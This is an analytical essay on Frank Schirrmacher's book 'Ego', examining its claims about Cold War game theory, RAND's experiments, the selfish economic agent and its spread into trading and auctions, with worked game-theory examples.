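# Frank Schirrmacher's "Ego: Das Spiel des Lebens": game theory, homo oeconomicus and "Number 2"

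## What does "Ego" argue, and who is Number 2?

Frank Schirrmacher's *Ego: Das Spiel des Lebens* ("Ego: The Game of Life", 2013) is a German book about the idea that people are selfish, which economists have long used as a simplifying assumption. Schirrmacher argues that strategists and economists in the United States turned this idea into a working tool during the Cold War, that it later spread to computers and markets, and that people have since begun to behave the way it describes.

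Schirrmacher was a journalist at the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), a leading conservative-leaning German daily. He became an editor in its arts and ideas section in 1985, head of that section in 1989 and one of the paper's publishers in 1994, as Albrecht von Lucke recounts in *Von Habermas zu Schirrmacher* (Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, 2014). His bestseller *Payback* (2009) was about computers and losing control over one's thinking, and drew on his own forgetfulness and failing concentration. *Ego* was his last book. He died of a heart attack on 12 June 2014, aged 54.

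### The book and its first readers

Karl Blessing Verlag published *Ego* in February 2013. Polity published Nick Somers's English translation, *Ego: The Game of Life*, in 2015, after Schirrmacher's death. The book has 31 short chapters in two parts. "Optimization of the game" has 22 chapters and starts in the radar rooms of the 1950s. "Optimization of the individual" has nine, with titles such as "Alchemists", "Transmutation of the soul" and "You".

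The 2008 financial crisis and the euro crisis that followed prompted the book. In the German preface, Schirrmacher writes that the social effects of the crisis motivated him more than the economic ones. The English translation reverses this. He regards the crisis as a symptom, the first system failure of what he calls the information economy.

The book's effect came partly from who had written it. In 2002 Schirrmacher told an interviewer that if there was a way forward, it lay in the free play of forces. But in August 2011 he published an article in the FAZ headlined "I am beginning to believe that the left is right". Jakob Augstein, publisher of the weekly *der Freitag* and a columnist for Spiegel Online, welcomed *Ego* as "an intellectual joy" and a hopeful political sign that scepticism towards the system was growing. Lidia Conde quotes him in her 2013 interview with Schirrmacher for The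 Corner, *Angela Merkel is only buying time with her European policy*. The sociologist Ulrich Beck wrote in *Die Welt* that the book read "like a sociological whodunit", a line the English publisher used in its NetGalley listing, *Ego* (2015).

Other readers called Schirrmacher a conspiracy theorist or paranoid. He answered in DW's *Digital disobedience* (2013) that describing paranoia is different from being paranoid, and that the paranoia lay in the systems. His fellow guest, the physicist and television presenter Ranga Yogeshwar, called the book an understatement, pointing out that it had appeared before the world learned of PRISM, the American surveillance programme. Some critics accepted Schirrmacher's analysis but complained that he offered no solution. In 2014, Von Lucke found the basic thesis unoriginal, since the left had been attacking the triumph of homo oeconomicus for years,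 but he thought the plot spectacular: nuclear strategists lose their jobs when the Cold War ends and take game theory to Wall Street.

### The terms he uses

Homo oeconomicus, or economic man, is economic theory's model of a person who consistently chooses what best serves his own ends. An economist can use the model without believing that such a person exists, much as an engineer can calculate with a frictionless surface.

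Rational choice theory explains behaviour by assuming that people choose the available option they rank highest. If a commuter drives although the train is cheaper, the theorist infers that she ranks time or comfort above the fare. Utility is a number that represents such a ranking. For car, train and bus, the theorist might write 2, 1 and 0 or 50, 7 and 3, because only the order matters. When outcomes depend on chance, the spacing between the numbers matters too. Someone whose utilities for three outcomes are 5, 3 and 0 will take the middle outcome for certain rather than toss a coin between the best and the worst, because the coin toss has an average utility of only 2.5. In both cases, the numbers don't show why someone prefers an option. The commuter may drive because she hates crowds or because she gives a sick neighbour a lift.

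Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose, as in poker, a price war or an arms race. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in a 1944 book. The mathematician John Nash, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, gave the field its central concept, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only his own. Everyone driving on the right is an example, because a driver who alone switched to the left would be worse off.

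Unlike that equilibrium, which suits everyone, the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma suits nobody. Schirrmacher gives this game the most weight in his preface. Two prisoners, A and B, sit in separate cells and cannot talk to each other. Each can either cooperate with the other by keeping silent or betray him. The table gives their utilities, with A's first.

| | B keeps silent | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
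| **A keeps silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A betrays** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to keep silent, he gets 3 for silence and 5 for betrayal, so he betrays. If he expects B to betray, he gets 0 for silence and 1 for betrayal, so he still betrays. Betrayal is also better if he has no idea what B will do. If B keeps silent with probability *p*, betrayal is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* on average and silence is worth 3*p*, so betrayal is better by 1 + *p*, which is positive for every value of *p*. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both betray and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had kept silent.

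Mutual betrayal is the game's only Nash equilibrium. If both prisoners betray, one who switches to silence lowers his payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium, because either prisoner can raise his payoff from 3 to 5 by betraying the other. If only one betrays, the silent prisoner can raise his payoff from 0 to 1 by betraying too. Promising each other silence beforehand would not help unless breaking the promise carried a penalty, since betraying a silent partner would still yield 5 instead of 3. Schirrmacher sees the game as a model of human relations in which betrayal is, in a phrase he quotes, "the rationally sanctioned norm".

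### The argument in five steps

In "Ego", the assumption that people act only in their own interest begins as a military precaution. In the early 1950s two powers had the atomic bomb, and one aircraft could carry the destructive force that had once taken whole squadrons. An American officer could not know what the Soviet Union was planning, but he could safely assume that it sought its own advantage and meant to deceive him. Schirrmacher's opening scene shows air-defence crews learning to treat the dots on their radar screens as moves by a poker player, while scientists from the RAND Corporation watch. RAND is an American research institute that the Air Force largely funded in its early years, and much of the early work on game theory took place there. In Schirrmacher's view, aiming at anything except winning would have been fatally careless. He also sees an ideological motive in the work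 of economists who feared totalitarian states. Such states claimed to know what was best for their people, so these economists designed a counter-model in which each person does only what is best for himself.

The same assumption made behaviour calculable, and this is the second step. A person whom one can understand only through his own particular character does not fit into a formula, whereas one who always seeks his advantage does. Economists, on this account, gave up asking what makes people tick and asked how people would have to tick for the formulae to work. Schirrmacher's example is a stranger who hands you ten euros. You can puzzle over his motives for a long time, or you can assume that he expects to gain something by it, and the puzzle disappears. Strategists could treat a Soviet disarmament proposal in the same way. What remains of the individual is a list of preferences, and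 for the purposes of the calculation it does not matter how he came by them. As Schirrmacher, in *Ego*, tells it, economists had until then frowned on mathematical models of human behaviour. (The English translator wrote "the social sciences".)

The third step is the computer, without which the formulae on paper would have changed little. Schirrmacher remarks that computers are bad at psychology and very good at maximizing profit. They could run the calculation at high speed, and soon in real time. They could also extend it from what the opponent is planning to what he will do if he knows that we know. Schirrmacher thinks the effect on the users mattered as much as the results. Officers who worked with these machines every day saw the same way of reasoning over and over, until no strategist believed any other way of thinking was possible. In his account, people and computers merged in two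 stages, first with the military and scientific computers of the 1950s and then with cheap mass-market machines from the early 1980s on.

The fourth step is game theory's move into civilian life after the Cold War. "Now it is not used against the Soviets but against all of us", The Corner reports him as saying. He has in mind finance, where banks and hedge funds use computers and game theory to work out what rival traders intend, and everyday life online, where companies infer from each click what a person wants. Schirrmacher calls the resulting order information capitalism, an economy that makes money by reading, predicting and steering what people think and do. He holds that its operators put a price on trust, feelings and friendships much as they do on shares, and that they have the technical means to do so for the first time in history.

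Schirrmacher connects this with economic imperialism, a term he takes from a few dissenting economists, who use it to mean that economic models have come to dominate nearly all the other social sciences. He extends the term to daily life, where he sees everything and everyone turned into economics. He sees the success of *Freakonomics*, a bestseller that explains everyday behaviour by incentives, as one sign of this. He suggests that readers buy such books in self-defence, because they already live in a world that treats self-interest as the core of reason.

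In the fifth step, people start to live by the model. Schirrmacher claims that contact with it changes people's behaviour, and that everyone is now in contact with it all the time. People polish their Facebook profiles for personnel managers and collect "likes" for the most private things, as bankers collect bonuses. Bluff and mistrust become as normal between acquaintances as they are at an auction. In the interview, he described life as a permanent auction in which each person must always be ready to sell himself. Anyone who fails to sell himself is considered at fault, which Schirrmacher compares to the alchemists blaming the impurity of the soul when they could not turn lead into gold.

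Schirrmacher argues that states face the same pressure. He cites a 2012 study in which, by his account, Bank of America used game theory to argue that rescuing Italy would be too expensive, while the cost of Europe breaking up would be acceptable. An investor may well want such an estimate, but Schirrmacher worries that governments will start to reason like investors, and that a model built as an investment strategy will produce the reality it describes.

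### Number 2 and the trap

Number 2 is Schirrmacher's name for homo oeconomicus once computers have brought the model to life. Until the middle of the twentieth century, he writes, the model was largely confined to academia, and it made sense partly because of its contrast with real people, whom everyone knew to be more complex and contradictory. That tacit understanding faded in the 1950s, and some economists soon forgot it.

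Unlike his ancestor, homo oeconomicus, Number 2 can influence the people he describes, even when the model is wrong about them. If an economist wrongly assumes that a reader always buys the cheaper of two novels, the reader can still buy the more expensive one, unaffected by the theory. An online bookshop that calculates the reader's preferences from his past purchases shows him its guess before he has chosen anything, so the guess becomes part of the setting in which he chooses. His next purchase then goes into the next calculation. Schirrmacher finds assumptions of this kind already built into e-books, "smart" appliances, financial markets and political life, where, he says, they also determine what counts as rational. He borrows the word "performative" for models that create the reality they model.

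Schirrmacher attributes the success of Number 2 partly to computers and partly to modern people's doubts about their identity. He argues that they no longer know what their identity is, or whether they have one, and that contemporary philosophy has encouraged this doubt. They therefore put up little resistance to a picture of themselves as nothing but a set of preferences. A few months after the book was published, he told DW that the digital self had in many cases already replaced the real one, and that the real self could not correct the copy because it did not understand how the copy had come about.

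The preface is built around the image of a trap. Trappers hide iron under leaves and earth so that it looks natural. Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, which Schirrmacher cites, recommends masking even the smell of the metal, because experienced animals associate it with destruction. Schirrmacher says the trap for humans is disguised as a law of nature, which holds that people are selfish, from their genes to their morals. The disguise matters because people think they are free to reject a theory, but not a law like gravity. Someone who takes selfishness for a biological fact has no reason to ask who assumed it or for what purpose, and will arrange his life around it. The theory also seems to succeed every time, since it can explain even the stranger's ten euros as self-interest.

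In Schirrmacher's comparison, a trapper studies where the animal sleeps and which paths it takes, then sets out bait that looks like an unexpected profit. The best trappers and the prey that escapes them each think like the other. Schirrmacher equates this skill with rational choice theory and game theory, "pure mathematics" that a programmer can put into a machine.

Schirrmacher qualifies the accusation in several places. He writes that the model was originally harmless and that homo oeconomicus did not start out as a profit-seeking monster. In his account, homo oeconomicus was also a figure of the Enlightenment, whose interests could include freedom, and sensible economists keep repeating that the figure is only an assumption. He calls the computer "innocent" too, since everything depends on who uses it and for what. He considers greedy fund managers a symptom, and says economists moved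 into a space that others had given up rather than invading it. He grants that the selfish model worked better than the ideologies of collective duty in whose name people committed mass murder in the twentieth century. He also acknowledges that other theories are at work in the information economy, but singles out rational choice theory and game theory as two of the most effective and the two that matter most for his story.

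## Did Cold War game theory produce the selfish agent?

Schirrmacher traces the selfish agent to the radar rooms of American air defence in the early 1950s. In his account, which opens *Ego*, the green glow of the screens hypnotizes the crews. Some men nod off, and an officer who survived the Second World War unhurt breaks his leg on the way to the coffee machine. Economists, psychologists and sociologists from RAND photograph the men's faces every thirty seconds. Their remedy is to have each man treat his screen as a poker opponent. The economists add that acting rationally can only mean acting in one's own interest.

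### The radar crews

RAND did experiment with radar crews, but psychologists ran the experiments to study teams. *The Story of SDD* (Marzocco 1956), an internal RAND history, traces the work to August 1950, when the psychologist John Kennedy suggested that RAND set up a psychology department. This led to the Systems Research Laboratory, whose staff in 1951 were the psychologists Kennedy, William Biel and Robert Chapman and the mathematician Allen Newell. RAND was short of space, so they worked at the back of a billiard room in Santa Monica, where they built a near-copy of the air-defence station at Tacoma, Washington. Their first crew, from February to June 1952, was made up of 28 college students. Military crews followed in 1953 and 1954.

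The crews watched aircraft move across mock radar screens, plotted their tracks, received early warnings and flight plans, and directed interceptors against attackers. The experimenters kept increasing the difficulty of the task to see how much a crew could handle. After each exercise they told the whole team how it had done and avoided judging individuals. Chapman (1957) reports in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* that the crews became able to handle several times their original load. They had learned to tell important information from unimportant and to take shortcuts in processing it. He attributes this to practicing under realistic conditions and being told their results.

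The broken leg is real too. Baum (1981), in *The System Builders*, quotes the experimenters' account of an officer who slipped off a dais during a simulated attack. The experimenters didn't notice for about ten minutes because the crew carried on. The officer came back the next day in a cast, saying that the others couldn't get along without him. Some of the men had bad dreams about bombers they had no interceptor for. Schirrmacher presents what is apparently the same accident as a symptom of trance, whereas the experimenters described it to show how absorbed the crew was. Baum also mentions the thirty seconds, which was how often the mock radar picture moved forward. Schirrmacher's description of sleepy crews may come from working radar stations, since the visitor he quotes wrote in 1955, after the laboratory's last run.

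Chapman doesn't mention game theory, and the set-up left little room for it. The crew's actions hardly affected the enemy's flights, so his team computed them in advance. An enemy whose moves are all fixed beforehand isn't an opponent in the game theorist's sense. The crew members didn't compete with each other either, since Chapman wanted them to pursue the goal of the whole system. In 1959 he and his three colleagues published their fuller report, *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, which explains the learning by comparing the organization to an organism.

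Schirrmacher is more convincing when he says that people and machines were merging, though the laboratory's work did not amount to training in egoism. Chapman hoped that a crew and its equipment, studied as one system, would become as predictable as a closed mechanism. But according to *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a conference paper on the laboratory's history, the psychologists struggled to keep their distance from what they were studying, because the simulation needed their constant intervention.

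### Where game theory came from

Schirrmacher writes that the economists at RAND "invented something they called 'game theory'". But the mathematician John von Neumann had published game theory's first major theorem in 1928, in a German paper on parlour games, twenty years before RAND became an independent corporation. The theorem concerns zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses.

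Suppose two players each show a coin, and A wins a euro if the coins match while B wins it if they differ. If A always shows heads, B will notice and win every time. If A tosses his coin, he breaks even on average whatever B does, and B can hold him to that by tossing too. Von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has a value of this kind. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities with which A and B mix their options, and *E*(*p*, *q*) is A's average winnings, then

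max over *p* of min over *q* of *E*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *E*(*p*, *q*).

The left side is the highest payoff A can guarantee himself whatever B does, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which B can hold him. This is close to the rule that Schirrmacher says the crews learned, "expect the worst". It also fits a remark he quotes from one of the trap's architects, that a player must accept that "the universe has singled you out to be its personal enemy". But worst-case reasoning suits zero-sum games, and a conflict between two nuclear powers is not zero-sum, because both would lose a war.

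Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote their 1944 book at Princeton, while the Soviet Union was an American ally. In *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, Roth (1993) credits that book with setting off a wave of experiments on how people behave in games. RAND gave the young theory money, staff, problems and a textbook, McKinsey's *Introduction to the Theory of Games* (1952). *Introduction to the Theory of Games* considers how each "rational agent" should maximize his expected gain, and applies the answer to chess, bridge, poker, economics and military strategy. This range of applications supports Schirrmacher's claim that the theorists thought their methods were universal.

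His account of Chicago needs more correction. He says many of RAND's economists belonged to a "neoclassical" school at the University of Chicago, which taught that people are egotistical and markets are truth machines. Neoclassical economics, which explains prices by the choices of individuals, was the mainstream far beyond Chicago. Around 1950 the university also housed two rival groups, the Cowles Commission, which was an institute for mathematical economics, and the circle around the free-market economist Milton Friedman. Cowles had the closer ties to RAND, and Kenneth Arrow worked for both. Charles Hitch, who led RAND's economists, had come from Oxford. So RAND's connection to Chicago ran largely through people who didn't share the faith in markets that Schirrmacher attributes to them.

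### Two early tests

RAND's mathematicians soon checked whether people played as the theory predicted. In January 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood had two colleagues play a game a hundred times in a row. It was the prisoner's dilemma, though the story about prisoners was added later. The players were Armen Alchian, an economist, and John Williams, head of RAND's mathematics division. The table gives their payoffs in cents, with Alchian's first.

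| | Williams betrays | Williams cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
| **Alchian betrays** | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

Each man does better by betraying, whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium outcome is therefore betrayal in all hundred rounds, which would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents. Instead Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times, and they earned 40 and 65 cents. These figures imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both betrayed in only 14.

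Econlib (2013) repeats a story from the economist Barkley Rosser that the mathematician tried cooperating first and Alchian was slow to reciprocate. The players' written comments fit this. According to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, one player expected mutual betrayal at the start and later kept betraying now and then because he resented earning less than his partner. The partner called him a "stinker" and retaliated in the next round. Both cooperated from round 83 to round 98. Alchian then betrayed in round 99, and both players betrayed in round 100.

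Dresher and Flood concluded that people don't tend to choose equilibrium strategies. John Nash objected that the two players in their experiment had played one long game rather than a hundred short ones. In theory this makes no difference if both players know which round is last, because betrayal is certain in round 100, so nobody can gain by cooperating in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But Nash thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to reason this way in practice, and expected people to play as if the game were open-ended. In an open-ended game, each player can cooperate until the other betrays him and then betray in every round after that.

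Suppose there is a chance *d* of another round after each one. If Williams keeps cooperating, he expects 1/(1 − *d*) cents in total. If he betrays, he gets 2 cents now and half a cent in every later round, for an expected total of 2 + ½*d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good for him when *d* is 2/3 or more. For Alchian the threshold is 1/2. Two entirely selfish players can therefore cooperate as long as they are likely enough to meet again.

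The result counts against Schirrmacher's picture of betrayal as the rational norm, since RAND's own staff mostly cooperated and Nash was surprised that they hadn't done so more efficiently, but it doesn't show that they were unselfish. Later work favours Nash's reading. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, players who could change their choice at any moment during a minute typically reached about 90 per cent mutual cooperation, while cooperation among players who met only once fell close to zero. Early results were less consistent. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found that some experimenters got little cooperation even in repeated play while others got a lot, which he attributed to differences in technique between economists and psychologists.

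The second test is famous in a simplified form. Schlembach (2014), in *Wo endet das Leben eines Konservativen?*, an essay on Schirrmacher's death, writes that the theorists enlisted their secretaries to prove that self-interest rules everywhere, and that the secretaries cooperated every time. In the more detailed version of Flood's trial, one secretary could have a sum of money for herself, or she and a colleague could have a larger sum if they agreed on how to divide it, which is not a prisoner's dilemma. If the sums were 100 and 150 dollars, for example, Flood's rule of "splitting the difference" would give the first secretary her 100 plus half of the extra 50, leaving 25 for her colleague. The secretaries instead shared the whole sum equally.

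With those sums, the first secretary gives up 25 dollars that she could have had without asking anyone. There is no second round in which her colleague could repay her, although she may have wanted to stay on good terms with her. A model in which people maximize money fits her worse than it fits Alchian and Williams, but one pair of secretaries is weak evidence about people in general.

Schlembach complains that the theorists didn't treat such results as a refutation. Flood, at least, took them seriously, and he didn't think that game theory had already found the formula for human nature. His *Some Experimental Games* (1958) proposes changes to the theory based on six experiments and analyses, one of which suggests that players start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one. His RAND paper *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments* studies games in which a player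 can improve his strategy during play, and starts from a model that two other researchers had developed to explain how rats learn.

### Does utility have to be selfish?

Schirrmacher holds that mathematics can capture behaviour only if people always act out of self-interest. Any game theorist would object that the calculation needs consistent rankings of outcomes, whatever the motives behind them. *Game Theory* (Kahn and Mann, 1957), another RAND paper, requires only that the participants do "not have identical objectives". Two aid agencies competing for the same lorries can be in a prisoner's dilemma although neither wants anything for itself.

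Each prisoner's best choice depends on how much he cares about the other. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 can be read as years of freedom, and each man's utility as his own payoff plus *a* times the other's. If B keeps silent, A gets 3 + 3*a* for silence and 5 for betrayal, so silence is better once *a* exceeds 2/3. If B betrays, A gets 5*a* for silence and 1 + *a* for betrayal, so silence is better once *a* exceeds 1/4. Above 2/3, silence is therefore A's best reply to either choice, and the same holds for B. With *a* = 0.8, the utilities are:

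| | B keeps silent | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps silent** | 5.4, 5.4 | 4, 5 |
| **A betrays** | 5, 4 | 1.8, 1.8 |

Mutual silence is now the only equilibrium. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each prisoner wants to betray a silent partner but keep silent if the other betrays. The original dilemma survives only below 1/4. A strict theorist would add that utilities should already include such feelings, so if the prisoners care about each other that much, 5, 3, 1 and 0 are not their real utilities.

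I find this decisive against the claim that the mathematics itself is selfish, though it leaves Schirrmacher with a good reply.

Nobody can observe *a* directly, so anyone who applies the theory has to replace utility with something measurable, usually money or survival. McKinsey writes of gain, and Dresher and Flood paid in cents. If the analyst may instead choose *a* after the event, the theory can explain any behaviour, which is Schirrmacher's complaint about the stranger with the ten euros.

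Roth describes an episode that supports Schirrmacher's case more than anything in the radar room. In the early 1950s Nash and three colleagues had people bargain for real money and found that those in equal positions often agreed on equal shares. The four recommended that future experiments use unequal games, "so that there would be no obviously fair method" of settling the matter. They also wanted to restrict how players could negotiate until a meaningful theory became possible. These proposals come close to Schirrmacher's charge that economists fitted people to their formulae. However, experimenters in every field simplify to isolate one thing, and these four said openly what they were doing.

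### What the historians found

Philip Mirowski's *Machine Dreams* (2002) supports Schirrmacher on the role of computers. Mirowski argues that von Neumann, military money and the computer reshaped post-war economics, until economists came to treat the individual as a processor of information. But in his account, economists were slow to accept game theory, and von Neumann lost interest in it and turned to computers. Researchers in the field also differed in their politics. Tomas Rangil (2006) studies the scholars around Kenneth Boulding and Herbert Kelman at the University of Michigan, a group Mirowski calls the "peacenik's Rand", in the years when researchers were building formal theories of conflict. These scholars worked in the same field but opposed the military.

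After his work at the radar laboratory, Newell wrote the Logic Theorist, an early artificial intelligence program, with J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, quotes Shaw as saying he saw artificial intelligence as a way past the limits of operations research, the mathematical planning developed during the war. Simon became one of the best-known critics of the perfectly rational economic man.

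S. M. Amadae offers the best support for Schirrmacher's claims about ideology. In *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003) she argues that rational choice theory, much of it from RAND, gave American liberals a defence of democracy and markets against Marxism. Arrow is central to her account. RAND wanted to know whether a strategist could treat a whole nation, such as the Soviet Union, as a single player with its own utility. Working on that question led Arrow to prove that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. He allowed those rankings to include people's ideas of justice, so his theorem didn't require citizens to be selfish, even though it came out of Cold War research.

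Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason*, published after Schirrmacher's death, comes even closer to his thesis. She traces the prisoner's dilemma from nuclear strategy to free-market political theory, where she thinks it displaced an older liberalism that expected people to refrain from harming one another. But she describes a change that came through books, university departments and decades of argument, and her argument doesn't depend on a moment when soldiers learned egoism from a screen.

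Paul Erickson, in *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015), describes a less continuous history. Early enthusiasm cooled when game theory proved hard to apply to real military problems. Psychologists, biologists and economists each took up parts of it for their own purposes, and it became a standard tool in economics only in the 1970s and 1980s. Schirrmacher says little about those decades. If the model of the selfish agent had come out of RAND with military backing, it is hard to see why economists took so long to adopt the mathematics.

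The closest match in tone is *The Trap*, a 2007 BBC television series by Adam Curtis. Like Schirrmacher, Curtis starts with RAND, Nash and the secretaries and ends with a society that treats people as suspicious calculators. He emphasizes Nash's paranoid schizophrenia, but Nash fell ill in 1959, about nine years after he worked out his equilibrium. Curtis also has the elderly Nash concede on camera that he may have overemphasized rationality, whereas Schirrmacher's anonymous architects never make such a concession.

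### The charge of conspiracy theory

Schlembach worked on economic policy at the Hanns Seidel Foundation, which is close to Bavaria's conservative CSU party. She admired Schirrmacher and shared many of his worries, but she could understand why critics saw conspiracy theories in the book. Her own complaint is that he never looks at the people who actually run the system. He describes physicists conquering Wall Street but stays abstract about who they were.

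Schirrmacher's answer, that he was describing paranoid systems and was not paranoid himself, has some force. He told DW that these systems depend on the question of what a person is planning and hiding. A trading program that searches for rivals' intentions fits that description, and a bank could want one without any plot being involved. But in his first chapter Schirrmacher also writes about the people who "designed the mind of the new human", and says of the game-playing hedge funds that came later, "It was probably even their intention." That is a claim about what particular people wanted, and only their letters, memoranda and reports could support it. Such papers survive for the radar laboratory, and they show three psychologists and a mathematician trying to work out how a crew can keep track of more aircraft.

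## Was that agent built into markets and computers?

Optimization means searching for the best way to reach a goal, as a satnav does when it looks for the fastest route and treats the traffic as given. The satnav would use game theory only if it also accounted for other drivers choosing their routes in response to one another. Schirrmacher tends to conflate the two, since both look like the cold pursuit of advantage. But nearly all commercial software optimizes something, so we learn little from his claim that Number 2 runs on today's machines unless we distinguish optimization from game theory.

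### Trading

In the preface to *Ego*, Schirrmacher describes trading programs that disguise their share deals from "predatory" rivals, and predators that feed others false information. He says today's hedge funds use Cold War game theory models. He also cites the anthropologist Caitlin Zaloom, who worked as a trader, as a witness to fully automated trading. But Zaloom's book *Out of the Pits* (2006) is mainly about human traders, on the floor in Chicago and at screens in London.

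Physicists did move to Wall Street, some well before the Cold War ended. Emanuel Derman, for example, joined Goldman Sachs in 1985. The physicists mostly brought statistics and the mathematics of random motion, which underlies option-pricing formulas. One of the clearest personal links to the Cold War is the mathematician James Simons, who broke codes for a defence institute before he founded the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. The fund searched prices for patterns, which is closer to codebreaking than to poker. Fortune (2014) calls David Whitcomb, a former finance professor, "quite possibly the father" of high-speed trading.

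Game theory has a firmer place in the academic study of markets. In 1985 the economist Albert Kyle published a model of a trader with inside knowledge. Suppose the trader knows that a share is worth €2 more than its price, and that each share he orders raises the price of his whole order by one cent. If he buys *x* shares, he gains €*x*(2 − 0.01*x*), which peaks at €100 when he buys 100 shares. If he bought 200, he would push the price up by the full €2 and gain nothing. The one-cent rise is itself the result of a game between the insider and the dealers. The dealers see only the total of all orders, and they set the price by working out how likely it is that an insider is behind them. The insider chooses his order knowing this.

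This closely resembles the mind-reading Schirrmacher describes. But a trading program can get the same benefit without modelling anyone's intentions, by estimating from past deals how far its orders move the price. Trading firms keep their code secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of them also model other traders' intentions.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the official report, quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash* (2017), a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule took no account of an opponent, and it kept the program selling when homo oeconomicus would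 have stopped.

High-speed traders at first built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. They then sold about 2,000 of them as the price fell by about 3 per cent in three minutes, according to the official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In the next stage, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect, the high-speed traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, largely with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program's rule allowed it to sell 90 more contracts for every 1,000 they traded. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and the price of the E-mini stabilized. In individual shares and funds, over 20,000 trades still went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

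Kirilenko and colleagues had the records of every account for that day and the three days before, and found that the high-speed traders' holdings moved with prices in the same way during the crash as before it. The combined net holdings of all the short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. On the three earlier days, prices tended to rise in the second after high-speed traders bought, and stayed higher for the next 20 seconds. One explanation is that these traders react to news before slower traders can withdraw outdated offers. Doing so is self-interested, but it requires speed rather than working out what a rival is thinking.

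A better example of bluffing became public in 2015, after Schirrmacher's death. American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with using a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, so that other traders would mistake them for real selling pressure. He pleaded guilty in 2016. He had also done this on the day of the crash, though economists dispute how much he contributed to it. The trick fits Schirrmacher's description of false signals and works only on traders and programs that try to infer intentions from orders.

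### The 22 seconds

The Corner introduces its interview with Schirrmacher by saying that people now hold a share for 22 seconds on average, down from four years not so long ago, and asks how anyone can hold such a co-owner accountable. In the interview, Schirrmacher recommends *Dark Pools* (2012) by the journalist Scott Patterson, which gives both figures and attributes the 22 seconds to "one professor's estimate".

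In The American Prospect (2013), Wallace Turbeville, a former Goldman Sachs vice president, identified the professor as Michael Hudson, an economist who had said in a January 2011 interview that the average had gone *up* from 20 to 22 seconds in a year. Hudson told Turbeville that he first heard the number from traders and then checked it against exchange data weighted towards very active shares. Hudson never published the work. Turbeville thought slight inaccuracies didn't matter.

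The 22-second figure is far too low. Marotta On Money's *What Is The Average Holding Period For A Stock?* sets out the usual calculation for the New York Stock Exchange. Shares worth $21.3 trillion, divided by annual trading of $20.16 trillion, give an average holding period of about 12.7 months. For the average to be 22 seconds, the entire market would have to change hands more than 1,000 times in each six-and-a-half-hour trading day, about 284,000 times the actual volume. PolitiFact found other estimates of about four months from Credit Suisse and eight from the World Bank in 2016, and SmartAsset cites a Reuters analysis that gives 5.5 months.

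These averages mislead too, because they mix long-term owners with fast traders. In a company with 1,000 shares, 990 might stay with the same people all year while the other ten change hands 100 times each. Total trading is then 1,000 shares, so the formula gives an average holding of one year, although nobody holds for about a year and then sells. A very short average can therefore describe fast traders in busy shares without describing shareholders in general. According to Washington's Blog, in *70% Of All Stock Market Trades*, the related figure of 11 seconds came from the founder of the trading firm Tradebot, who told students in 2008 that his own firm typically held stocks for that long. By October 2010 people were repeating it as the average for the whole market, and *No, Average Stock Holding Period Is Not 11 Seconds* (2010) found no data to support that claim.

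The Corner's question about accountability therefore concerns the wrong people. High-speed firms usually end the day with few or no shares, so slower owners keep most of the votes at a company's annual meeting.

### Auctions

Online auctions support Schirrmacher much better. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth €10 to Anna, €8 to Ben and €5 to Clara. If all three bid what it is worth to them, Anna wins, pays €8 and gains €2.

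Anna can't do better with a different bid. At €9 or €50 she still wins and pays €8, because her bid doesn't set the price. At €7 she loses the painting and her gain of €2. Ben can't do better either. To win he must bid more than €10, and he would then pay €10 for something worth €8 to him. Bidding what the painting is worth to you is best whatever the others bid. If the highest rival bid is *m* and the painting is worth *v* to you, winning brings you *v* − *m*. You want to win when *v* is greater than *m* and lose when it is smaller, and a bid of exactly *v* ensures both.

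The economist William Vickrey analysed this rule in 1961 and shared the Nobel prize in 1996. In *Die Wirtschaft ist nichts anderes als ein Spiel*, an interview with Hauptmeier and Poganatz from around 2004, the game theorist Axel Ockenfels gives eBay as a successful example of the rule. He adds that honest bidding works only if buyers know exactly what the goods are worth to them, because otherwise the most optimistic bidder tends to win.

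The rule assumes selfish bidders. If Ben resented Anna, he might bid €9.50 to make her pay more. Yet under this rule, selfish bidders have no reason to bluff or to find out what the others are planning, which is the opposite of what Schirrmacher expects from a society run on game theory.

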